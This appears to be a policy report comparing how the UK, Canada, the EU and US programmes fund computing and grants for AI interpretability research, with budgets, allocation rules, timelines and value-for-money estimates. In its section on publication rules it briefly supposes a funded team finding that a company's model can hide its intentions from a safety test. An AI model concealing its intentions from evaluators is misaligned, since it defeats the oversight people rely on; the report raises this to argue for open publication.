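UKRI grants computing time through several routes, with different limits and purposes. The table includes the three routes listed in Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* and an earlier one, Innovator, which closed to applications in January 2026.

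| Route | GPU-hours per project | Time to use them | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Researchers in UK universities, companies and other organisations |
| Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | Small and medium UK businesses |
| Innovator (closed) | 50,000–150,000 | 6 months | Research and development linked to national priorities |
| AI Open Access | 50,000–1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | Projects that use AI for science |

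Projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit the country, according to the University of Cambridge's *Access to Dawn*. None of the routes was designed for interpretability, but a university group could apply through Gateway.

Ten thousand GPU-hours is enough, for example, to train one set of cross-layer transcoders for a fairly small model. Exploratory work on a large model would use it up quickly. A group that reserved 12 GPUs to hold Llama 3.1 405B would exhaust its award in five weeks, whether or not it was running experiments.

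Larger projects have more difficulty getting support. Under the Innovator route, UKRI accepted fundamental research but expected applicants to have used a Gateway award first. If they had not, it treated the first month as a trial and held back most of the computing time until the team had shown that its plans were feasible, according to *AIRR Innovator route*. This is a sensible way to avoid wasting large awards. But the route offered only 2 million GPU-hours in total, enough for between 13 and 40 projects, and no money for salaries.

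AI Open Access is more generous, with a budget of up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, according to the *AI Open Access call*. That is about a sixth of what the machine could provide in a year. At £1.20 per GPU-hour, the largest award would be worth about £1.7 million, more than the Alignment Project's usual maximum. But projects must fit the government's priorities for AI in science, such as new materials, nuclear fusion, medical research and quantum technologies.

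A group that wants 100,000 GPU-hours to train sparse autoencoders on a language model therefore has no obvious place to apply. It could try to present its work as "AI-driven research and scientific discovery", which the call also covers. But that category, like NAIRR's broad focus areas, rewards researchers who are good at describing their work as something else. It would be better to add AI safety and interpretability to the list of priorities. This would cost nothing extra, because reviewers could still reject weak proposals.

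In July 2026, the government also added a cloud access call to its guidance, *AI Research Resource* (2026). Cloud computing could help with exploratory work if researchers can start and stop machines when they like, instead of waiting for time on a supercomputer.

### Company money in a public fund

The Alignment Project would be considerably smaller without funding from companies. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total and would pay for 12 average projects. OpenAI says its contribution doesn't influence the selection process and only increases the number of vetted projects the fund can support. This is believable because applications had closed five months before OpenAI joined, and experts had already reviewed a large pool of proposals.

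City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* argued at the launch that the fund's heavy reliance on corporate partners raised questions about its independence, since the most powerful models remain proprietary and the companies have resisted full transparency. The fund would also lose a lot if OpenAI withdrew its $7.5 million grant, while the company would hardly notice the saving. DIGIT reported that OpenAI was close to a deal valuing it at $850 billion, and the grant is less than a thousandth of 1% of that.

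A company could steer the fund most directly through the choice of projects. The institute lets each funder score full proposals by its own criteria. Public funders have good reasons to want this, since a Canadian agency, for example, may need to spend its money on Canadian researchers. The same rule would allow an AI company to favour research that improves its products or avoid research that might embarrass it. There is no evidence that any company has done so, but outsiders would find it hard to tell, because a company can leave a proposal for other funders instead of blocking it.

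Two of the fund's expert advisers also have ties to AI companies. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on OpenAI's board, and Sydney Levine is a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, according to the AI Security Institute. The advisers guide the fund's research priorities, while the panel and selection board choose the projects. Clear rules on when an adviser must withdraw from a discussion are more practical than excluding everyone with a company connection, which would remove much of the expertise in such a small field.

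The institute considers conflicts of interest from the outline stage onwards and judges proposals by criteria it sets in advance. It also keeps research sponsors, who are its own staff, off the final panel so that they can't argue for teams they have helped. That rule does little about pressure from a funder.

The rules on publication are weaker. The institute decides on restrictions case by case, depending on the funder and the project's subject. Projects it funds directly get a standard agreement, but other funders may set different terms. Suppose a company-funded team finds that the company's model can hide its intentions from a safety test. The public would want to know, but the company might prefer to fix the problem quietly. A short delay is reasonable if publishing would help attackers, but a funder should not be able to prevent publication.

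The ELLIS project is reassuring because its results could cast doubt on safety tests that AI companies use to defend their products, and the team plans to release everything openly. But the government funded it through DSIT, so it isn't evidence that a company would support such work.

The institute could answer much of the criticism by disclosing which funder paid for each project and requiring every funder to accept the same guarantee of publication. Disclosure would let outsiders see whether companies' choices differ from the government's. If OpenAI only wants to increase the number of projects, as it says, it should have no objection to either change.

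### Credits and dependence on one supplier

The institute says the fund has a "substantial compute budget with AWS and other providers". At the launch, Transformer named Anthropic as another source of computing. Computing credits are cheap for a cloud company to provide because it can offer spare capacity, but they are worth a lot to researchers, who might otherwise have to spend their grant on the same machines.

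A team can spend AWS credits only with AWS, so it may build its experiments around Amazon's systems and store its data there. This is a particular concern for interpretability researchers because large sets of saved activations are slow to move. When the credits run out, the easiest option is to start paying Amazon. Teams can make switching providers easier by using standard software such as PyTorch and storing few activations.

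The type of credit also influences what researchers study. The institute offers credits for both cloud computing and APIs. Cloud credits pay for GPUs, on which a team can load an open-weight model and run any experiment. API credits let programmers send text to a company's models, and usually pay only for the models' answers. A fund that relied mainly on API credits would push researchers towards testing behaviour and away from interpretability, even if nobody intended this.

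Teams don't have to use credits. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* allows them to budget for cloud computing, and the grant covers all eligible costs. They can also buy minor equipment, but not long-term capital equipment, which probably rules out a GPU server meant to last for years. Teams can request dedicated hardware if their work has special security or safety needs.

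### Connecting the two programmes

Public supercomputers could reduce this dependence, but the two programmes have little formal connection. Although UKRI is a partner in both, the Alignment Project's application guidance offers computing from AWS and doesn't mention AIRR. A British team that wants an Alignment Project grant and GPU-hours from AIRR has to apply twice, to different reviewers on different timetables.

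This is partly because AIRR is a national facility and the Alignment Project is international. The ELLIS team works in Germany, so it would not meet AIRR's requirement to carry out projects in the UK. Company credits are more practical for such teams.

The institute and UKRI could attach a Gateway award to every British team's grant that needs one. Even if all 60 projects were in the UK and each used the full 10,000 GPU-hours, the total would be 600,000, or just over 1% of Isambard-AI's annual capacity. The institute's reviewers have already judged the research, so UKRI would only need to check that the code runs on its machines.

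UKRI could also use Isambard-AI to host a shared model service that runs NDIF's software. Sixteen of the machine's GPUs could keep Llama 3.1 405B loaded all year. At £1.20 per GPU-hour, that would cost about £170,000, which is less than half an average Alignment Project grant. UKRI would also need to pay the engineers who maintain the service. It should ask interpretability groups how often they would use the service before setting aside the hardware.

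## Canada and the European Union: general AI computing and separate research grants

In Canada and the European Union, the public bodies that pay for AI computers are mostly separate from those that pay for research. An interpretability group has to ask one body for salaries and another for GPUs, whereas Britain's Alignment Project can give a team a grant and cloud credits together. Separating the two lets one supercomputer serve every science, but can add months to a project.

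On the same day in April 2024, Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau promised C$50 million for a new Canadian AI Safety Institute and 40 times as much, C$2 billion, for AI computing, according to *Federal budget to pump $2B into AI compute* (Hemmadi, 2024).

### Where the C$2 billion goes

Canada started with little public computing power. Hemmadi cites a study by the Dais, a think tank, which found that universities and public bodies in Canada controlled 41 petaflops of computing power in November 2023. (A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second.) The United Kingdom had twice as much and the United States about 90 times as much.

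Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* sets out the main parts of the plan. The department's briefing for its minister, *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025), breaks down the public half in more detail.

| Part of the plan | Amount | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| AI Compute Challenge | Up to C$700 million | Builders of commercial data centres |
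| AI Compute Access Fund | Up to C$300 million | Companies that buy computing |
| Public supercomputer | C$705 million | Researchers and companies |
| Secure computing facility | C$95 million | Government and industry |
| Near-term public computing | C$200 million | Mainly researchers |

Half of the C$2 billion is for companies, which will also share the two largest public facilities. The C$200 million for near-term computing is the part most clearly meant for researchers. Canada's three national AI institutes (Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton) each get C$20 million over four years to expand their own computing. A health data project called VITAL gets up to C$30 million.

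Another C$83.6 million goes to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, the non-profit that coordinates the country's shared research computers, under a three-year agreement published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. The Alliance and the three institutes together get about C$144 million, or 7% of the C$2 billion. Some of the Alliance's share pays for storage, datasets and software.

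The supercomputer would give researchers much more, but Canada has not yet chosen who will build it. *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* (McLauchlan, 2026) puts the programme at C$890 million and reports that the government expects to name the host early in 2027. That would be almost three years after Trudeau's announcement.

### Money for companies

Trudeau said the AI Compute Access Fund would help both companies and scientists buy the computing they needed immediately, but the fund that opened in 2025 takes applications only from companies. Riehl (2026) reports in *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* that a company must be incorporated in Canada, have fewer than 500 employees, have either revenue or a substantial round of investment, and have a plan to sell an AI product. Neither university groups nor non-profits that study models and publish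 their findings can apply.

In May 2026, the Canadian government announced C$66 million for 44 companies, an average of C$1.5 million each. That round alone exceeded the five-year budget first promised to the Canadian AI Safety Institute. In November, the government announced another C$52 million for 45 companies. Applications had closed in July 2025, ten months before the first announcement and 16 months before the second.

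The government added C$700 million to the fund in its June 2026 AI strategy, bringing the total to C$1 billion. The fund pays up to half of a company's cloud computing costs, or up to 80% if the provider is Canadian-owned. The current call is for health and life sciences, so even a start-up that sells interpretability tools would probably have to wait for a later call.

In its 2026 budget, the Canadian government promised to help Canadian AI companies get access to 500 megawatts of computing, mainly by guaranteeing data-centre builders that somebody will buy their capacity. Scott (2026) reports in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* that the whole country currently has about 300 megawatts of AI data-centre capacity. Small companies struggle to get any of it because builders prefer large foreign customers with good credit. Extra supply could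 eventually lower prices for universities as well, but the government hasn't said that any of the 500 megawatts is for them.

### The Toronto system

The Digital Research Alliance of Canada spent about half of its C$83.6 million on one machine at the University of Toronto. *Accelerated AI Investments* describes the Alliance's call for "rapid deployment" of AI computing, which was open to the seven institutions that already ran its national systems. Toronto won C$42.5 million, of which C$40 million was for the 2025–26 financial year and C$2.5 million was for staff and running costs over the following two years, according to the university's *AI compute infrastructure at U of T receives $42.5 million federal investment*.

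Researchers across Canada can use the system. AI minister Evan Solomon said it would support training models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Training a model takes far more memory than running one, so a machine that can do this could easily hold Llama 3.1 405B for interventions.

Staff and running costs make up only 6% of the award. The university's supercomputing centre, SciNet, will provide technical support, but its engineers will also help people in medicine, engineering and the humanities. An interpretability group would probably have to write its own code for splitting experiments across GPUs, or install NNsight and get help from its developers in Boston.

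### How short the supply is

Hemmadi reported that in 2022 the Alliance received requests for almost five times as much GPU time as it could provide. The Alliance's own figures support this only if capacity is defined narrowly.

The Alliance allocates most of its computing through an annual Resource Allocation Competition. According to Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *2022 resource allocations competition results* (2022), researchers requested 9,070 GPU-years, about three times the 3,062 available. In the next competition, they requested 3.8 times the available capacity, according to Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *2023 Resource Allocations Competition Results* (2023). The Alliance aims to reserve a fifth of its capacity for smaller users outside the competition, and the 2023 requests came to 4.8 times the remaining four-fifths. Researchers would have submitted most of those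 requests in late 2022, so this ratio is probably the source of the "almost five times" figure.

The shortage had eased by the 2025 competition. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) reports that it met 31% of GPU requests that year.

| Competition | Requests compared with total capacity | Requests compared with awards | Share of requests met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3.0 times | 4.2 times | 24% |
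| 2023 | 3.8 times | 4.9 times | 20% |
| 2024 | 3.9 times | 4.8 times | 21% |
| 2025 | 2.3 times | 3.2 times | 31% |

Capacity tripled between 2024 and 2025 as new machines opened, while requests grew 83%. If requests had stayed level, the Alliance could have met more than half of them. New hardware seems to attract new demand, so the Toronto system may not shorten the queue by much.

These ratios exaggerate the shortage. The Alliance says most applicants ask for more GPU time than they need and then don't use all of it. In 2025 it awarded only 70% of its GPU capacity, while turning down more than two-thirds of what researchers had asked for. Anyone with an account can run jobs on the remaining 30% when there is room. Some machines were much more popular than others. The Alliance awarded slightly more than the full capacity of Narval, a cluster in Quebec, but only 44% of the GPU capacity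 of Trillium in Toronto.

### How a group applies

The Alliance measures GPU time in "reference GPU units", in which a fast chip counts as several slow ones. One 80 GB H100 counts as 12.2 units, and a 40 GB A100 as four. A group must ask for at least 25 units for a year, the equivalent of two H100s or about 18,000 GPU-hours.

This minimum is awkward for interpretability because training a set of cross-layer transcoders takes a lot of computing for a university group, but may take too little to enter the competition. A group below the minimum would have to use the Rapid Access Service, which requires only an account but doesn't guarantee when a job will run. Many groups get more than the minimum this way, especially if they submit short jobs and can wait. Short jobs with flexible timing suit activation patching fairly well, but not exploratory work.

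Larger requests go through the competition, and the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RAC application guide* sets out the rules. The lead applicant must be a faculty member at a Canadian institution and can lead only one research application at a time. The application can be up to ten pages, compared with three for NAIRR. Technical staff check whether the software will run and whether the request is reasonable, and academics in the same broad field score the proposal.

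Reviewers judge what the team will do and whether it can do it. The guide tells them to give less weight to why the research matters. This divides the work sensibly between two funders, since the body that pays for the research has already considered its importance. It should also help interpretability compete with subjects that sound more urgent. However, the size of a GPU award depends partly on evidence that the group has used GPUs before, which puts new groups and those moving up from small models at a disadvantage.

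The Alliance usually reduces requests instead of rejecting them. Suppose a group asks for 12 H100s for a year to hold Llama 3.1 405B and is granted 31% of that, the average. This equals fewer than four GPUs running all year, which is too few to load the model. The group could instead use all 12 for a total of about 16 weeks, in batches, whenever the scheduler has 12 GPUs free.

The competition's second route could solve this problem. The Alliance gives "research platforms and portals" up to three years of computing if they serve many researchers. A Canadian team could apply to run a shared model service on NDIF's software. Keeping 12 H100s running would use less than 1% of the Alliance's 2025 GPU capacity and cost about C$171,000 a year, based on the Alliance's estimate of C$1,167 per unit per year. The team would need its own engineers, because the Alliance expects these services to run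 with minimal help from its staff.

### The money for safety research

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, a small office in the federal innovation department, opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It pays for research through two organizations. The National Research Council, a government laboratory, runs projects that the government chooses, and CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, funds projects that researchers propose.

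In the 2025 briefing, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists "studying how AI systems work and interact with the real world" among the institute's three priorities. Interpretability fits this well, but so does a survey of how people use chatbots. The projects described so far are mostly about other things:

- CIFAR announced ten Catalyst grants for high-risk research in June 2025. Their themes are misinformation, models that follow human values, and safety in real-world use. Each supports up to two postdoctoral researchers.
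- CIFAR started two longer projects, called Solution Networks, in November 2025. One is on fake content in the justice system and the other on bias against dialects.
- The National Research Council had started 13 projects by December 2025, on subjects such as deepfakes, robots, AI agents and benchmarks.

The department doesn't name interpretability as the subject of any of these 25 projects, though some of the Catalyst projects may examine models' internals. A team that wants to align a model with human values, for example, could start by finding out how the model represents those values. CIFAR gave C$1 million to the Alignment Project, whose four Canadian awards are also mainly about other subjects. Canada's dedicated safety funding therefore appears to support little interpretability research, even though Canada has many of the researchers who could do it.

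Canada's June 2026 AI strategy included C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, as McLauchlan (2026) reports in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*. This is the same amount as in 2024, and it is unclear whether it is new money. If it is, the institute could afford a dedicated call for interpretability grants. C$5 million would fund ten grants of C$500,000.

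General research funding may matter more. The same strategy pays for about 70 more Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. The chairs programme gives leading researchers long-term funding and has appointed more than 125 since 2017. Since 2008, the federal granting councils have also put over C$1.5 billion into AI research that academics proposed themselves. Professors can use either kind of funding to study interpretability without waiting for a call for proposals on the subject. Canadian spending on interpretability is therefore hard to measure, because researchers don't have to label their work as interpretability to get funded.

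### One project in Canada

A hypothetical professor has trained a lie detector on the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model and wants to know whether it works on Llama 3.1 405B. She wins a Catalyst grant in the June 2025 round and hires a postdoctoral researcher, who starts in September. She then needs 12 H100s for the equivalent of six months. The application guide and the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RAC Fast Track Application Guide* provide the dates for computing.

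| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | CIFAR announces the grant |
| Early September 2025 | The postdoctoral researcher starts and tests code on small models through Rapid Access |
| 23 September 2025 | The computing competition opens |
| By 31 October 2025 | The team consults the Alliance's technical staff |
| 4 November 2025 | Applications close |
| Late March 2026 | The Alliance sends out results |
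| Early April 2026 | The allocation starts, and the team can plan its first experiments on the large model |

The team gets its guaranteed share of the machines ten months after winning the money. If it receives the average 31%, it can run 12 GPUs for about eight weeks, which the Alliance would value at roughly C$26,000. If the postdoctoral researcher costs C$80,000 a year, the seven months between September and April cost C$47,000, so the wait could cost more than the computing is worth.

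The researcher could usefully spend those months testing code on small models, which the Alliance advises applicants to do before asking for more computing. The team might also get enough GPUs through Rapid Access to try the large model early. But it would still have to plan its first year around a date unrelated to the research.

Missing the deadline makes the wait for computing time much longer. If CIFAR had announced the grant in December 2025, the next competition would have closed on 3 November 2026, according to SHARCNET's *Press Releases*. On the same schedule, the allocation would start in April 2027, 16 months after the award.

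The professor could instead apply for computing before she has a research grant, since the eligibility rules require a faculty post and an account but not a grant. She might then get the GPUs and have nobody to use them, and low use could reduce her next award.

Mila, Vector and Amii each have their own computing and C$20 million to expand it. CIFAR's safety programme draws on researchers from these institutes, so many of its winners can probably avoid the wait. The wait mainly affects researchers elsewhere, who have fewer local machines.

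CIFAR and the Alliance could fix much of this cheaply. Giving each of the ten Catalyst projects the minimum allocation of 25 units would use 1.3% of the Alliance's 2025 GPU capacity and cost about C$292,000 a year. Technical staff would still need to check the requests, but the teams wouldn't have to wait for an annual deadline. The Alliance left 30% of its GPU capacity out of the 2025 awards, so it could provide these units without taking an allocation away from anyone.

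### The European Union

European researchers also apply separately for money and computing. EU research money comes mainly from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027. Computing comes from the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a partnership of the EU, European countries and companies. McLauchlan counts 14 supercomputers, ten quantum computers and 19 "AI factories" in its network. The AI factories combine computing with technical help and training, and the EU set them up largely for start-ups and small companies.

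Part of Horizon Europe funds joint projects, usually by teams from several countries, on subjects the European Commission has chosen. The European Research Council (ERC), also part of the programme, lets individual researchers choose their own subjects. Its Starting Grants, for early-career researchers, are normally worth up to €1.5 million over five years. An AI Forge team could get nearly as much, but for only one year. Interpretability researchers can apply for ERC funding without waiting for a call on the subject, but they compete with proposals from every other area of computer science.

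EuroHPC gives out small allocations of computing time for testing and developing code, and larger ones through scientific peer review. A Starting Grant doesn't include any of this computing time. Researchers can instead use part of the grant's budget for commercial cloud computing, but that leaves less money for salaries.

Suppose a researcher in Vienna wanted a 2025 Starting Grant to train sparse autoencoders on a 70-billion-parameter model. She would have applied by October 2024. A panel would have read her proposal and, if it liked it, interviewed her before the council announced the winners in September 2025. She would then have had to sign the grant agreement, recruit her team, use a small EuroHPC allocation to measure how much computing each training run takes, and write a second proposal for a large allocation. She could easily have reached the spring of 2026, 18 months after her first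 application, without starting the main experiment.

A researcher could save time by testing her code on EuroHPC while the council is still considering her grant application. She would have to do that work herself or with students paid from other sources, which favours researchers who already have a group.

Canada joined EuroHPC in October 2026, and Canadian researchers and companies will be able to apply for time on JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany. This could help a group that needs more GPUs than the Alliance can offer before Canada's own supercomputer opens, though the group would have to write a third application for a third set of reviewers.

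## What each way of funding costs, reaches and can show for it

The programmes differ too much in size and purpose for a ranking to be very useful, but an interpretability group would want to know the same few things about each. The table spreads each multi-year budget evenly over its years.

| Programme | Cost per year | What it provides | Who can use it | How users are chosen | Models they can study | Evidence on use and results |
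|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDIF | $2.25 million, plus GPUs | Shared model service, library, training | People with a US affiliation or collaborator | Open registration | Open-weight models it hosts or loads on request | Over 110 papers using the service or library; no usage figures |
| NAIRR | $7 million for the operations centre; computers extra | GPU-hours and donated services | Organisations in the US | Reviewers, then a matching committee | Open-weight | About 900 teams and educators; no count for interpretability |
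| OMAI | About $30 million, half from NVIDIA | Fully open models | Anyone | No selection | Olmo and related models | Regular releases; a few outside studies |
| DARPA's XAI (ended 2021) | About $18 million | Four-year contracts | 12 teams | DARPA's call for proposals | Mainly image, video and game-playing systems | Tests on 12,700 people; no common ranking |
| AI Forge | Up to $1.5 million per project | One-year contracts, plus computing | US universities | One abstract each, then a pitch | Probably open-weight | None yet |
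| Alignment Project | £27 million for one round | Grants and computing credits | Researchers worldwide | Staff shortlist, then a panel | Open-weight; closed models mostly through text | 60 awards; too early for results |
| AIRR | About £70 million | GPU-hours | Projects in the UK | Separate calls of different sizes | Open-weight | Nothing specific to interpretability |
| Canada | C$28 million for shared research computing; C$10 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute | GPU time and, separately, grants | Mainly Canadian faculty | Annual computing competition; separate grant calls | Open-weight | 31% of GPU requests met in 2025; little sign of interpretability grants |
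| European Union | Up to €300,000 per Starting Grant; computers extra | Grants and, separately, GPU time | Researchers in Europe | Two separate reviews | Open-weight | Nothing specific to interpretability |

The costs are not directly comparable. AIRR's figure covers computers but not researchers, the Alignment Project's covers mostly researchers, and the NAIRR centre's covers neither. Cost per recipient is therefore a poor measure of their relative efficiency. The centre's $7 million works out at less than $8,000 for each of NAIRR's 900 or so recipients, while an average Alignment Project award is about $600,000.

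Every row also leaves out the applicants' time. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, point out that universities are not reimbursed for work on unsuccessful proposals. More than 800 teams applied to the Alignment Project, which made 60 awards. If each outline took one person a week, the applications took about 15 years of researchers' time. NDIF's users write no proposals, and budgets don't show the time this saves them.

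### How many GPUs academics have

How much a group gains from public computing depends on what it already has. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. If those GPUs had 80 GB of memory each, the typical respondent could run interventions on a 70-billion-parameter model but not on Llama 3.1 405B, and probably had no money to rent the extra hardware.

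*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that accepted papers on large general-purpose models used a median of four GPUs. The mean was 46 because a few papers used many more. Researchers may have chosen projects to fit the GPUs they had, so the median doesn't show that four GPUs are enough for good research. The figures also leave out projects that teams abandoned for lack of hardware, since those never became papers.

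National computing programmes have not evened out access. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at "R1" universities, those that do the most research, made up about 71% of users of NSF's shared computers and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. This is partly to be expected, since those universities employ many researchers. But R1 universities also differ widely in what they spend. In 2024, the median R1 university spent $6.1 million on computing research in states that NSF targets for extra support because their universities have won little federal research money, compared with $14.9 million in other states.

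A service that requires neither a proposal nor a local engineer should help poorer universities most. NDIF could check this by publishing which universities its users come from.

### When sharing a node saves money

Running one eight-GPU node all year takes 70,080 GPU-hours. Suppose each group that wants to study a large model would otherwise reserve such a node for 200 hours, or 1,600 GPU-hours. Sharing one year-round node would then take about as many GPU-hours as separate reservations for 44 groups, and fewer if more groups shared it.

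If groups took turns with the node, 44 reservations of 200 hours would fill the whole year. Sharing it saves money only if the GPUs would otherwise be idle for much of each reservation, while researchers load the model, fix their code and think about the results. If each group's experiments keep the GPUs busy for only 20 of its 200 hours, one shared node could in principle serve 438 groups a year.

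The price of a GPU-hour doesn't affect the break-even point if everyone pays the same price, but it matters once the service also has to pay staff. Two prices give a reasonable range. The lower is AIRR's £1.20 per GPU-hour, or about $1.60. The higher is $4, which is an assumption because commercial prices vary with the provider and the length of the contract. *Quantitative analysis of the value of investment in research facilities* (Snapp-Childs, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 finding that renting from a cloud company would have cost a university between 2.5 and 3.7 times as much as running its own supercomputer, and $4 is 2.5 times AIRR's price.

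They also put the annual cost of an entry-level computing specialist at roughly $100,000. With three such people, the break-even number of groups is

(cost of the node + $300,000) ÷ what one group would otherwise spend

| | Everyone pays $1.60 | Everyone pays $4 | Service pays $1.60, groups would pay $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One node for a year | $112,000 | $280,000 | $112,000 |
| One group's 1,600 GPU-hours | $2,560 | $6,400 | $6,400 |
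| Break-even without staff | 44 groups | 44 groups | 18 groups |
| Break-even with three staff | 161 groups | 91 groups | 65 groups |

Staff cost more than the hardware in every column, but a group working alone needs engineering too. If the service saves each group two weeks of a specialist's time, worth about $3,850, the break-even point in the first column falls from 161 groups to 65.

Some groups can't share a loaded model, such as those that want to train a sparse autoencoder or study an unusual checkpoint. If a share *s* of the groups need the node to themselves for 200 hours and the rest need 20 hours of actual computing, the most groups it can serve in a year is

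8,760 ÷ (200*s* + 20(1 − *s*))

This gives a limit of 230 groups if a tenth need exclusive use, 134 if a quarter do and 79 if half do. A service that needs 161 groups to break even would run out of capacity once about a fifth of them needed exclusive use. The practical limits are lower, because a node that is busy around the clock has long queues. NDIF should charge groups for exclusive use or send them to NAIRR.

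NDIF itself costs much more than this example, at about $2.36 million a year for its award and one node at the public price. Savings would cover that if about 370 groups each saved $6,400, or about 230 if each also saved two weeks of engineering. The award also pays for NNsight and a training programme, which benefit people who never use the service, so NDIF could be good value with fewer groups.

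The calculation assumes the groups would have done the same experiments anyway. For a group that could never have rented the node, the benefit is research it could not otherwise have done.

### Why counts of users and papers are not enough

Funders usually report the benefit as counts, such as numbers of users or publications. From 2011 to 2022, NSF paid for XSEDE, a national service that helped researchers get time on supercomputers and use them well. When NSF renewed it with $110 million over five years, *National Science Foundation Awards $110 Million for XSEDE 2.0 Program* (Zverina) reported that more than 6,000 people had used its computing and data services in the previous year and that about 14,000 publications had credited XSEDE and its related resources over four years.

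Snapp-Childs and colleagues explain that such a count combines research that could have gone ahead on another machine, research that would have happened more slowly or less well, and research that wouldn't have happened at all. Suppose 100 interpretability papers used a public service. Without it, 60 would have used a university cluster, 25 would have studied a smaller model and 15 would not exist. The service can truthfully report 100 papers, but its additionality is 15 papers and an improvement in 25 others.

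Several programmes can also count the same paper. A team might train autoencoders for an Olmo model on NAIRR time, test them on NDIF and pay its students from an NSF grant. The resulting paper would appear in four tallies. Adding up the grants held by a facility's users has the same problem. By that method, $200 million of spending on XSEDE "leveraged" $4.5 billion of research.

Heavy use of a computing system is also weak evidence that it produces useful research. One member of the team, who ran university supercomputers for 30 years, recalls a doctoral student who kept rerunning an analysis to avoid writing a dissertation.

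Funders could ask users what they would have done without free computing. Most lead researchers with XSEDE allocations said they could not have done their research without XSEDE. Their answers are useful, but researchers who want their free computing renewed have a strong incentive to say this.

### Studies of earlier public computing

The best-known attempt to value XSEDE is Stewart, Costa and colleagues' *Use of accounting concepts to study research* (2023). They listed the services XSEDE delivered between 2014 and 2021, estimated what each would have cost on the open market and divided the total by XSEDE's budget of about $21 million a year. When a service had no market price, they surveyed its recipients, for example by asking supercomputer centres how many extra staff they would have needed without XSEDE.

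Each dollar bought services worth $1.87, according to a cautious estimate based on valuing supercomputer training at the price of a Microsoft Excel course. A second estimate, based on the price of more advanced Linux training and similar substitutes, was $3.24.

The cautious estimate depends heavily on the estimated $37.5 million of hardware that XSEDE staff saved by speeding up the software of LIGO, the project that detected gravitational waves. Without that item, the estimate falls to about $1.61. Leaders of XSEDE helped write the study, and Indiana University says its part of the work received formal funding from XSEDE in 2019. But the team published its data and deliberately set many of its prices low.

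More importantly, the ratio measures only whether NSF bought the services cheaply. Stewart and colleagues explicitly exclude what would have happened without XSEDE. A facility could score well by efficiently supporting research that nobody needed. The study covers support services but not the supercomputers, so it is most relevant to NAIRR's new operations centre.

Snapp-Childs, Hart and colleagues later tried to value the research itself, from scientific papers to lives saved. They calculated that XSEDE paid for itself if it deserved at least 1% of the credit for the results. They needed to establish how much credit it deserved, but the 1% is an assumption, and the right figure could be lower if most users had good alternatives.

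HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015) describes a study of 212 institutions, led by Amy Apon of Clemson University. The study compared institutions that had one of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers with those that didn't, looking at how many papers and doctorates each group produced given its number of faculty and the test scores of its incoming graduate students. The institutions with supercomputers did better, most of all in chemistry. But universities that can afford a supercomputer can also afford better laboratories, which faculty numbers and test scores don't account for.

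A study of Purdue University from 1999 to 2020 has a similar weakness. Snapp-Childs and colleagues report that each extra $100,000 in salaries for computing support staff was associated with $14 million more in annual research spending. They interpret this and similar results from other universities as causal. But one entry-level employee is unlikely to bring in $14 million a year, and Purdue probably hired more support staff partly because its research was growing. Staff explained more of the variation in research spending than hardware did, which at least fits the evidence that interpretability groups are short of engineers as well as GPUs.

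The evidence closest to interpretability comes from research on language processing. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) analysed 13,921 papers from three leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Papers that reported more computing power tended to get more citations, but computing power explained little of the difference in citations. Many papers didn't report their GPUs, and researchers with few GPUs presumably choose questions that need few. The result gives little reason to expect extra hardware alone to produce better papers.

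### Two studies with better comparisons

*Innovation Under Resource Constraints* (Boudou and McKeon, 2024) avoids much of this problem by drawing on how XSEDE allocated computing time. Reviewers recommended how much time each project needed without knowing how much was available, and XSEDE then used a formula to cut the recommendations to fit the supply. Two similar projects could therefore get different shares of what they needed because one had applied in a busier quarter.

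Boudou and McKeon compared 711 projects, adjusting for the recommended amount, the field, the starting year and the share of NSF funding, which the formula took into account. Receiving an extra ten percentage points of the recommended time led to about 15% more papers. Researchers with more time also explored newer and less popular topics. Their papers appeared in journals of similar quality, though their least-cited papers got fewer citations.

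The effect is surprisingly large. The average project already received 90% of its recommended time, so ten more percentage points is only about 11% more computing, but papers rose by more than 11%. This may be partly because the study counts only papers that credited XSEDE, so if a team ran out of time and finished on its own university's cluster, its paper might not count. The study also omits 230 projects with no credited papers, although a project's share of computing time did not significantly affect its chance of being in the sample.

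The study measures the value of more computing time for people who already had some, mostly in fields such as materials science and biophysics. *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science* (Aldighieri and Malpassi, 2026) provides evidence on first getting access, by examining the first university computers. Between 1951 and 1969, 184 American research universities opened computing centres, often years apart because the machines were so expensive.

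Aldighieri and Malpassi compared subjects that had relied heavily on manual calculation in the early 1940s with subjects that hadn't. They did this at universities that had a computer and at those still waiting for one. After ten years, output in the more exposed physical sciences had risen about 15% relative to the less exposed ones, and citations per paper about 22%. (The two economists used computing donated through NAIRR, so their study is itself one of its results.)

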